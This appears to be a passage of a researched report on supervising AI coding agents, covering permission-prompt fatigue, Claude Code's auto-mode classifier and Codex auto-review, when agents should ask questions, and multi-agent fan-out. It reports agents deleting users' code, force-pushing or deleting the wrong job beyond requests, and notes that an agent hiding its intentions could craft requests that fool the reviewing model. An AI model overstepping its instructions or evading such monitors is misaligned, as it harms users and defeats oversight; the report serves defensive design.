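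| *EduPanel* | About 25% of ratings | 44% | 10% |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not given |

People caught the most where bad items were common and the least where they were rare, as research on rare targets would predict. But the studies differ in almost every other way. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, and they spent under two and a half minutes in total on their decisions.

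Yan's study also offers a rough test of whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In another group, an automatic check allowed eight routine actions and left each person with ten prompts, including all seven unrequested actions. These participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among those who answered all 18 prompts. The difference may be due to chance, but it shows no sign that people judged better with fewer prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from cutting 60 prompts to 30.

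Developers' feeling of being in control is a poor guide to how many problems they catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. Yan's participants also reported high control under every permission design, including the one that let through the most unrequested actions.

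### Fifteen dangerous prompts a year

Suppose the billing developer answers 60 prompts a day for 250 working days. That makes 15,000 prompts a year. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, which is an assumption and not a measured rate, the developer faces 15 dangerous prompts:

| Catch rate | Stopped in a year | Approved in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| 13.6% (average) | 2.0 | 13.0 |
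| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.8 | 14.2 |

Early in a session, 83 of every 100 dangerous commands got past the testers. Late in a session, 95 did. Fatigue and declining vigilance can explain at most the additional 12. The rarity of dangerous commands, old habits and prompts that are hard to understand are more likely explanations for the first 83.

The developer might also never find out that they approved dangerous commands. At a catch rate of 5%, the chance of stopping none of the 15 is 46% (0.95^15). Some dangerous commands do no damage when they run, so a developer could approve all 15, see nothing go wrong, and conclude that the prompts are a formality.

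### Is there a safe number of prompts?

The evidence doesn't support any fixed number of prompts a day. Anthropic reported only an early catch rate and a rate after 50 prompts. These don't show where the decline begins or whether it is gradual, so 50 can't be taken as a limit. The 50 prompts were also counted per session, and no one has tested whether a new session, a lunch break or a night's sleep restores the catch rate. If the rate fell because the testers were learning how rare danger is, none of these would help.

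A limit of 50 prompts a day would also achieve very little. Suppose, generously, that the developer catches 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts of each day and 5% during the last ten. About 12.7 dangerous commands then get through a year. If the developer could judge the last ten as well as the first 50, 12.4 would still get through. The limit would prevent about one dangerous approval every three years.

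The time prompts take is a better argument for reducing their number. At 20 seconds each, 15,000 prompts a year take about 83 hours, not counting the time needed to get back to other work. At the average catch rate, the developer spends about 41 hours answering prompts for each dangerous command stopped.

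## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

Fewer approval prompts help only if the important ones remain. The billing developer can stop approving test runs without much risk, but should still approve changes to the live customer database. A team can decide which actions need approval by considering how easily someone could undo them, how much they would affect and whether the person asked for them.

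### Sorting the actions

A developer can restore an edited file from its last saved version but can't unsend an email. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined cases where agents damaged or leaked users' files. Among those with a known outcome, 31% were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable. Some users permanently lost work they had not yet saved to version control. The same edit can therefore be reversible in one project but not in another, and saving a version before starting the agent makes many of its later actions safer.

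Reach matters because an action outside the project folder can damage the developer's other files, the company's servers or a customer's account. The harm extended outside the project in 42% of those cases and stayed inside it in the rest, so an action isn't safe just because it stays in the folder. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes another risk, in a system where agents help run scientific computations. The agents can normally edit the user's project files freely, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could change the settings that limit the agent.

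The action should also match the request. Emptying a test database is fine if the developer asked for a fresh start, but not if the agent decided that the old data was in the way. In the same study of files, the model pursued the wrong goal in 76 of the 290 reports and went further than the user wanted in 50. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. These reports are public complaints, so they show what goes wrong but not how often.

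A team can then let an action run freely, settle it with a fixed rule, send it to an automatic check or send it to a person. Free running suits actions that are easy to undo, stay inside the project and follow from the request. A fixed rule works when the answer never depends on the circumstances. Some actions vary too much for a rule and come up too often for a person, so an automatic check, usually a second AI model, can judge those. A person should get the actions that are hard to undo and that depend on something only that person knows or has the authority to decide. For the billing job, the result might look like this:

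| Action | Easy to undo? | Stays in the project? | Requested? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the checkout page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs freely |
| Run the shop's tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixed rule: allow |
| Delete the live orders table | No | No | No | Fixed rule: refuse |
| Run a payment library's setup script | Unclear | Unclear | Indirectly | Automatic check |
| Change the live customer database | No | No | Indirectly | The developer |
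| Email customers about subscriptions | No | No | No | The developer |

Suppose that 47 of the day's 60 prompts were for edits and test runs, ten were for scripts, downloads and other commands that vary, and three were for changing the live database, emailing customers and releasing the new version. Only those last three would now reach the developer. If the developer spent two minutes on each, six times as long as before, they would take six minutes in total instead of 20.

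*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement with no automatic check. Deny rules come first, then allow rules, and a person judges whatever is left. In this example, the developer would answer 13 prompts instead of three.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026, as the programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, noted that day. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

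1. The user's own rules apply first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a permission prompt and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. Reading files and editing files in the working folder need no further review, with a few exceptions such as protected settings files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the automatic check, a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

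If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The check has a list of risky kinds of action, including releasing software to customers, changing the structure of a live database and destroying files that existed before the session. It also tests whether the user authorised the action, using a strict standard set by Anthropic. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. A few limits, such as the one on sending private data outside the company, apply even if the user asks.

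These defaults won't suit every team, and they change. Anthropic's early description of auto mode listed pushing code straight to a project's main branch as blocked, but the current documentation lists it as allowed. If the web shop's site updates itself whenever the main branch changes, such a push is a release, and the developer should write an ask rule for it. By default, the check treats servers with "prod" in their names as live, so it might not recognise a live server called "shop-main" unless the developer lists it.

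The developer can also type "don't deploy until I've looked", and the check will block deployment until a later message lifts the restriction. But Claude Code may drop the original message when it shortens a long conversation, so a limit that has to last needs a deny rule.

If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 over a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. In a run with nobody available to answer, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with other work.

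Three blocks in a row probably have a common cause. When Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 10,000 tool calls from its employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about one in a billing day of 200 calls. If such mistakes were random, the chance of wrongly blocking three particular harmless calls in a row would be about one in 16 million. Usually, according to the documentation, the check lacks information about the company's systems. But the agent may also be repeatedly attempting something harmful, and the person has to work out which it is. The prompt after three blocks therefore deserves much more attention than an ordinary one. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by accident, since about 5,000 harmless calls would produce 20 wrong blocks at the same error rate.

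Codex has a similar arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The working agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases, and the other three reached the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

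### What people do when an agent asks too often

People who get too many prompts find ways to stop them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that lets some shell commands skip the prompt, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The share with a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which will run almost any code it receives, was 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

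Trębacz and colleagues found the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

An agent that asks for approval of every action can therefore end up less supervised than one that asks about only a few. The number of prompts may not be the only cause, since some users would have wanted the extra speed anyway.

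Careful rules are also hard to write in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes Yan's experiment, in which one group wrote policies for the simulated assistant before its day began. These policies blocked fewer unrequested actions than either case-by-case approval or automatic review. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams agree on their rules together rather than leave them to each developer's habits.

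Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably minor, because a Claude Code user who wants a small change can decline the plan and say what to change. Still, a developer who changes the billing plan can redirect hours of work, while one who answers a permission prompt decides on a single command whose purpose may not be obvious.

### What a person adds to the automatic check

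In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the check blocked 937 commands, a catch rate of 89.0%. Including the six extra commands that testers refused raises the rate to only 89.6%.

The testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of the 937 that it blocked. If they had done equally well on both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

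The billing developer would gain very little by answering all 15,000 prompts in addition to using the check. Of the 15 dangerous commands assumed for a year, the check alone would miss about 1.65, and the check and the developer together would miss about 1.57. Answering the prompts would therefore prevent one more dangerous command every 12 years, and would take nearly 1,000 hours over that time.

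Sending every blocked action to a person for a final decision could make things worse. If the testers could have overruled the check and had given the same answers, they would have kept only 137 of its 937 blocks. People might read more carefully after a warning from the check, but the experiment didn't test this.

A careful person could add more in real work, where the danger is often less obvious. Anthropic tried the early version of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might accept "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push. The person who typed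 those words knows whether they meant to allow one. If a careful reviewer caught half of the missed actions, which is only a guess, the combined catch rate would rise from 83% to about 91%. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who now reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours the automatic check, though less clearly. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. It counted harm as serious if it scored 7 or more on a scale of 0 to 10, and auto mode also did better at the other cutoffs Anthropic tested.

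The two modes are hard to compare because users chose which one to use and because Anthropic gives rates only for flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 3,000 automatic ones, perhaps because those ran longer. At the published rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would have involved serious harm, so auto mode would have the higher rate over all sessions. The real numbers could equally favour auto mode more than the published rates do. Anthropic also looked only at accounts that had agreed to let it use their data.

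### Where developers want the agent to stop

In their August and September 2026 survey, Wu and colleagues also asked developers when an agent should check in with them. The most common answer, at 65%, was for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted the agent to stop when instructions were ambiguous. Permission prompts help with those code changes. When instructions are ambiguous, the agent needs to ask a clarifying question, because it can misread the request while taking only harmless actions.

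Developers' past trouble with agents seems to shape when they want check-ins. Among those who had stepped in because an agent did more than they asked, 59% wanted a check-in when an agent departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Among those who had stepped in because an agent took too long or cost too much, 63% wanted a check-in when time or cost exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

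Developers who review code carefully still need these stops. Among careful reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code approved several risky types of action without close review less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that these comparisons give people something concrete to check, and they recommend that agents also show what an action will change before asking for approval.

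*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers' most common concerns were subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21) and losing their own understanding of the code (12 of 21). Approving single commands does little to address either concern. The sample is small, but these answers fit the far higher rejection rate for plans.

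In response, Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that uses the developer's past decisions to adjust how often it checks in. A statistical model scores each proposed change on 13 features, such as its size, how much other code it affects and how often the developer has refused similar changes. Changes with high scores run silently, those with low scores need the developer's approval, and those in between run at once but appear in a summary for later. This middle option is a useful addition to the four above, at least for changes that someone can undo.

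In a small test with the simulated history of a cautious developer, Hedwig checked in six times over 11 changes, including for all four changes that another AI model judged to need a check-in. Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask about such changes, stopped to ask about two of the four. With the simulated history of a permissive developer, Hedwig made four unnecessary check-ins and Claude Code made none. Shukla and colleagues ran each test once and haven't yet tried Hedwig with real users.

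A more serious problem with learning from past approvals is that if a developer approves prompts without reading them, the agent will treat those clicks as evidence of trust and ask even less often. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A refusal is better evidence because hardly anyone refuses by habit. Hedwig also doesn't account for whether a change is reversible, so a run of approvals for safe changes could make it less likely to ask about a change that nobody can undo.

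### Should a person still approve every action?

Accountability is one reason to require a person's approval for every action. A company can discipline an employee who deletes its orders, and customers can complain to the company, but nobody can hold the automatic check to account. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers worried about answering for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live systems: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

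An engineer is responsible for what an agent does whether or not they are prompted to approve it. An approval given without reading creates a record of consent, which mostly helps the company decide whom to blame afterwards. Accountability is a much better reason to require approval for actions that commit a person to something. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Even an accurate message goes out in the person's name, so that person should decide whether to send it.

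People also have information that the check lacks. Anthropic's early design gave the check the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The check's inputs show that the user never named that job, but not whose job it is. The user might recognise the name at once. The billing developer may know that the accountant exports the customer table every Friday, a fact that appears nowhere in the code.

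A team can write some of this down. Anthropic lets companies describe their live systems, sensitive data and trusted services in ordinary language for the check to use. But no description will be complete, and unusual situations are the most likely to be missing. This is the best argument for keeping a person involved, but it applies only when the person reads the request and thinks about it. Someone who answers 60 prompts at 20 seconds each will rarely stop to remember the accountant, and is more likely to do so with three prompts at two minutes each.

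The agent and the check may also make the same mistakes. In Claude Code, both are usually Claude models, and both might mistake "shop-main" for a test server. Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, but this doesn't help if both start from the same wrong assumption. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless to the reviewing model.

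The testers' poor results on the commands that the check missed don't settle this, because the testers were in an unfamiliar environment, whereas the billing developer knows what "shop-main" is. Nobody seems to have measured how often an agent and its check share a false belief that the user would have corrected.

The safest response is to add protection that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but notes that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The billing developer could give the agent a copy of the customer database and keep the password to the live one. The agent could then write and test the change as often as needed, but only the developer could run it on the live database.

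## Deciding when an agent should ask a question

Restricting an agent's access can protect the live customer database, but the agent still has to guess or ask what the shop wants to do when a card payment fails. A wrong guess can waste an afternoon's work, while an agent that asks about every choice leaves the developer little time for anything else. Decision theory offers a way to weigh guessing against asking. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if someone answers a question before the agent acts. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this measure into a rule for agents built on language models.

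### The value-of-information rule

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer wants to retry failed payments for a week, and a 20% chance that the subscription should end at once. Building the wrong version would cost the developer 60 minutes of rework, and a question costs them 5 minutes. (These numbers are invented.) The rule has five steps:

1. List what the user might want and give each possibility a probability. Here that is 80% and 20%.
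2. Work out the expected result of each action and take the best. Building retries loses 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average and ending subscriptions at once loses 48, so the best the agent can do without asking is to lose 12.
3. Take a possible question, imagine each answer, and find the best action after that answer. Average the results by how likely the answers are. If the developer's reply settles the matter, the expected loss is zero.
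4. Subtract the second step from the third. The answer is worth 12 minutes.
5. Subtract the cost of asking. The question is worth 12 − 5 = 7 minutes, so the agent should ask.

If there are several possible questions, the agent asks the one with the highest net value, updates its probabilities and starts again. It acts once no question has a positive net value.

When an answer would settle the matter, an agent that is right with probability p should ask if (1 − p)L > c, or equivalently if p < 1 − c/L, where L is the minutes lost to a wrong guess and c is the minutes a question takes. With L = 60 and c = 5, the agent should ask whenever it is less than about 92% sure.

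A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. For example, if the payment library handles all banks the same way, the agent has no reason to ask which bank most customers use, even if it doesn't know.

The short version assumes that the developer answers correctly. If a hurried developer picks the wrong option one time in ten, asking cuts the chance of a wrong build from 20% to 10%. That saves six minutes, barely more than the time lost to the question. An agent that is 90% sure would gain nothing by asking, because the reply is no more reliable than its own guess. If the developer answers wrongly with probability e, the agent should ask when (1 − p − e)L > c, which lowers the confidence threshold in this example from 92% to about 82%. The answer is also less useful if the developer just accepts an option that the agent has marked as recommended.

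In Dong and colleagues' version, the language model supplies most of these numbers. It gives its probabilities, suggests a few questions and predicts how a user with each possible intention would reply. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time would skip the question about failed payments, losing 12 minutes on average to save 5.

### How the rule performed in tests

Dong and colleagues tried the rule on four tasks with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnose one of 15 illnesses, pick a flight for a traveller, or buy a product from a request with some details removed. The score was the reward for the final choice minus a penalty for each question. They compared the rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking until the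 model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

By the researchers' count, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned only the alternatives. With the rule, GPT-4.1 chose flights as well after an average of 1.5 questions as it did with the fixed approach after four. It diagnosed 78% of the illnesses correctly after about eight questions with the rule, compared with 53% after about six when it decided for itself whether to ask.

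The value-of-information rule takes the stakes into account, which a confidence threshold doesn't. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as correctly guessing the animal. In one pair of examples, a 90% threshold stopped the diagnosis after nine questions with the wrong illness, while the value-of-information rule asked thirteen and got it right. In the animal game, the rule stopped after eight questions with the right animal, while the threshold method asked nine more.

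The rule did worse when the penalty per question was high. On the combined animal and illness task, Gemini using the rule beat the best alternative by 0.34 to 1.36 points at the three lowest penalties. At the two highest, it lost by 0.90 and 0.96 points, and at the very highest, asking nothing would have scored better. The rule is meant to stop questions when the penalty is too high, so the model had probably overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' confidence was less accurate for illnesses than for animals.

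This version also treats the agent's action as final, but users often correct an agent afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these corrections in a method called REVOIR. The value of asking is the expected result after the answer, minus the effort of reading the question and replying. The value of acting is the expected result of acting now, plus whatever the agent could gain by trying again after a correction, minus the effort of that correction. The agent asks only if asking has the higher value.

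This can change the decision about failed payments. If the developer would notice the wrong behaviour at once and could have it corrected in 6 minutes, L is 6 instead of 60, and the agent should ask only if it is less than 17% sure. But if the developer would notice only half the time, and otherwise lose the full hour later, L averages 33 minutes and the threshold rises to 85%. Relying on corrections is therefore safe only where the user is likely to notice the mistake.

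Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. In the household, a version of REVOIR given examples of other users' preferences satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

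On the factual questions, the researchers compared users who could correct an answer with users who couldn't. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct answers, while the other methods needed more. Extra reasoning didn't replace the calculation, since at higher reasoning settings GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and its answers didn't consistently improve.

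Language models played the users in REVOIR's tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. That is reasonable support for the simulation, but simulated users don't tire of questions as people do. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and in the household test it had to ask all its questions before it started work.

### When an answer comes too late

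An agent often doesn't discover that it needs to ask a question until it has started work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much a delay hurts an agent's performance by removing a piece of information from a task. The agent couldn't ask for the information, but a message supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the task normally took. In other runs, the agent had the full request from the start or never received the missing information.

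The researchers distinguished the goal (what to produce), the input (which data to use), constraints (rules the work must follow) and context. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for the tasks where timing could make a difference and there were enough cases to be useful:

| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
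| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repair, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal early restored almost all of the lost performance, but learning it halfway through restored very little. Information about the input lost its value more gradually. In the code-repair tasks, an answer 90% of the way through still raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points over no answer, which contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

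Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to actions that the agent can't undo. They reason that if 40% of the actions so far depended on the missing fact, a late answer can recover at most 60% of its original value. But an agent repairing code can often undo its actions. If it learns halfway through that it should have changed a different function, it can restore the first one, which may be why late answers still helped. However, each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so a gap of five percentage points may be due to chance.

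Agents in a separate test had a tool for asking questions but didn't ask early. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently, partly because companies keep adjusting how readily their models ask. *Compare Versions*, a copy of Claude Code's release notes, says that Claude began to reserve multiple-choice questions for decisions it "genuinely cannot make itself" when Opus 4.8 arrived.

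GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude but completed fewer of the office sessions, 3% compared with 11%. The models differ in too many other ways to say the questions caused the gap, but frequent questions are not a reliable sign that an agent is working well.

### What an interruption costs

The hardest number to estimate is c. In the billing day, each question took two minutes to answer, but that leaves out the time the developer needed to get back to their own work. Dong and colleagues use the same value for every question and say they did this for simplicity. Research on office work, most of it much older than AI agents, gives a better idea of the range of c.

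Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. When an email or message alert drew people away, they spent about 10 minutes on the diversion and took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work. Mark, González and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, observed 24 office workers, who took about 25 minutes to go back to an interrupted task. The rule for when an agent should ask a question should not count all 25 minutes as lost, because people spent much of that time on other useful work.

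*The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes an experiment in which 48 students had to answer a set of emails. Those who were interrupted finished sooner, without any loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. A rule for when an agent should ask a question would miss these effects if it counted only minutes.

A natural breakpoint, such as the end of a subtask, is generally a better time to interrupt someone than the middle of a subtask. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) divided computer tasks into smaller steps and interrupted people at moments of high or low predicted mental load. The timing affected people's mood and how considerate they found the interrupting system.

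The only study here that looked specifically at programmers is Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), which analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmer started editing code within a minute of coming back in only about 10% of sessions. Most first looked around the code to remember what they had been doing. Some of those breaks will have been far longer than it takes to answer a question, so the result probably overstates how hard it is to resume work after a brief interruption.

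None of these studies involved questions from an AI agent, so the value of c for a developer is still a guess. The following table shows how much the guess matters. It gives the confidence below which an agent should ask, assuming that the answer settles the matter:

| Cost of a wrong guess | Question costs 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% | 50% | Never ask |
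| 60 minutes | 97% | 92% | 75% |
| A working day (480 minutes) | 99.6% | 99% | 97% |

For serious mistakes, c hardly matters and the agent should ask unless it is nearly certain, but for small ones the decision depends mainly on c. Two minutes is plausible when the developer is already looking at the agent, and 15 when the developer is deep in other work. Asking is therefore least disruptive just after the developer has sent the request, when they are still thinking about it. Gulati and colleagues found that an answer is also most valuable then.

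### Claude Code's 60-second timeout

A question also delays the work if nobody is there to answer it. Claude Code's question tool originally blocked all further work until the user replied, as Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version in which the agent stopped waiting after 60 seconds. The tool then sent the agent a message that the user might be away, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far."

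nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarises a detailed analysis of the program by the developer Olaf Alders. A countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 the dialog looked like an ordinary question that would wait. If someone had answered part of a set of questions and stepped away, the timer submitted those answers and the agent guessed the rest. The release notes listed 30 changes but didn't mention this one. The website promotes no-code software as a safer alternative, but Anthropic's own statements support the main points.

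Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Feedback inside the company had been good. Some users agreed that this was a problem, and one described leaving Claude to work for hours and returning to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question.

Aleksey Nogin reported the new behaviour on GitHub on 2 July, and the report received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. One complaint, made in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, was that a minute is too short. Someone with several agents open could also miss the countdown.

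The more serious objection was about safety. The timer didn't apply to permission prompts or plan approvals, so in principle a person still had to allow each risky action. But many users had turned those prompts off or written rules to skip them, and for them a question like "staging or production?" might be the last chance to stop the agent. Thariq wrote that he hadn't really intended the tool as a safety gate, but realised it had become one for some users.

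Anthropic reversed the default about two days after the report. It wrote in the release note that question dialogs no longer continue by themselves unless the user chooses an idle timeout, with options of 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and never. In the Hacker News post, Thariq Shihipar also apologised and said that the change should have been optional and in the release notes from the start. According to Anthropic's changelog, a later version also rejects an undocumented setting that let other programs add a timeout to a question.

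It isn't entirely clear what the optional timeout does now. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* reports that the agent takes whichever option is already selected on the screen, while the July message told the agent to use its judgement. The difference matters if an option is selected only because it is first on the list.

Other coding agents have had similar timers. Cursor users were reporting problems with one in June 2026. In OpenAI's Codex, a question can have a time limit, after which the program may settle it without the user. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, notes that a request for a setting to turn this off was still open on 31 July, and suggests instructing Codex not to treat silence as approval.

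The value-of-information rule helps show what was wrong with a single timer. After 60 seconds without a reply, the agent has no more information about what the user wants than when it asked, and a wrong guess would do as much harm as before. The only new information is that the reply may take a while, and whether that justifies a guess depends on the question.

Suppose the billing developer is away for two hours, and the delay is as bad as losing 20 minutes of their time. If the agent is 80% sure about the retries and a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes, guessing loses 12 minutes on average, so the agent should carry on. If a wrong guess would charge real customers and take two working days to sort out, guessing loses 192 minutes on average and the agent should wait, but a 60-second timer would make it act the same way in both cases.

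### Blocking, continuing or batching

An agent with a question can stop until it gets an answer, continue on a stated assumption, or save the question to ask with others. The tests of the value-of-information rule compare asking with acting, so they don't show which of these works best with real developers. But the drawbacks of each give a reasonable basis for choosing.

Blocking suits a question whose answer affects most of the remaining work, or one that comes just before an irreversible step. It is the standard behaviour for programs built on Claude Code's software. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that both permission requests and clarifying questions pause the agent until the program returns a response. An agent can do other work while it waits, provided the tool lets it leave the question open. For example, an agent that needs to know what to do about failed payments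 could meanwhile build the page where customers choose a subscription.

An agent can continue on a stated assumption when the choice is easy to change. It could assume three retries over a week, put both numbers in a settings file and list the assumption at the top of its report. If the developer wants four retries, the correction takes a minute. Writing the code this way reduces L, which can make the question unnecessary. The assumption has to be somewhere the developer will read it, since one buried in a long log is little better than a silent guess. Stating the assumption doesn't help with an irreversible action such as emailing every customer.

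Batching questions reduces the time a developer spends getting back to other work. If each of the day's eight questions takes two minutes to answer and five minutes to recover from, handling them separately takes the developer 56 minutes. Handling them in two groups of four, the most that Claude Code's question format allows at once, takes 26 minutes. Batching matters even more when several agents are running, because the same person has to answer all their questions.

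A question held back for a batch loses value while it waits, so the agent should ask about the goal in a first batch, before it builds anything. A question about a minor input can wait for the next natural break. Some questions arise only once the agent has read the code, so it should explore first, which it can do without changing anything. Anthropic encourages this by prompting Claude to use the question tool particularly in plan mode.

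The questions also have to come before the plan. Anthropic first tried having Claude submit its questions and its plan together, which confused the model because the user's answers might conflict with the plan it had just written. The developer would have had a similar problem if a finished plan for three retries had appeared next to a question about whether to retry at all.

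## Supervising several agents at once

A developer waiting for one agent can start a second or a third. This uses time the developer would otherwise lose, but all the agents depend on the same person for answers, approvals and review. Under the rule for a single agent, whether it should ask a question depends on the harm a wrong guess could do compared with the time the developer would spend answering. When several agents are running, answering one can also delay the others.

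### Fan-out

Robotics researchers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it, and interaction effort, which is roughly the time each contact takes.

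Fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

If an agent runs unattended for 20 minutes and each contact takes 5, the fan-out is (5 + 20) / 5 = 5. The developer spends 5 minutes with each agent in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

A revised formula in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides activity time (how long a robot makes progress after an instruction) by interaction time. An agent that stands idle during each 5-minute contact has an activity time of 20 minutes, so the fan-out is 20 / 5 = 4. Both answers describe a developer with five agents, four working and one getting attention.

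Olsen and Wood changed the formula because their measurements of neglect time were too long. They had timed how long a robot could run if nobody touched it, but people stepped in earlier, either because they saw it heading for a dead end or because they didn't trust it. A team that estimates fan-out from its logs could easily make the same mistake. A coding agent may run for 20 minutes without stopping, but if it misread the request three minutes in, its neglect time was three minutes. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that their model is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

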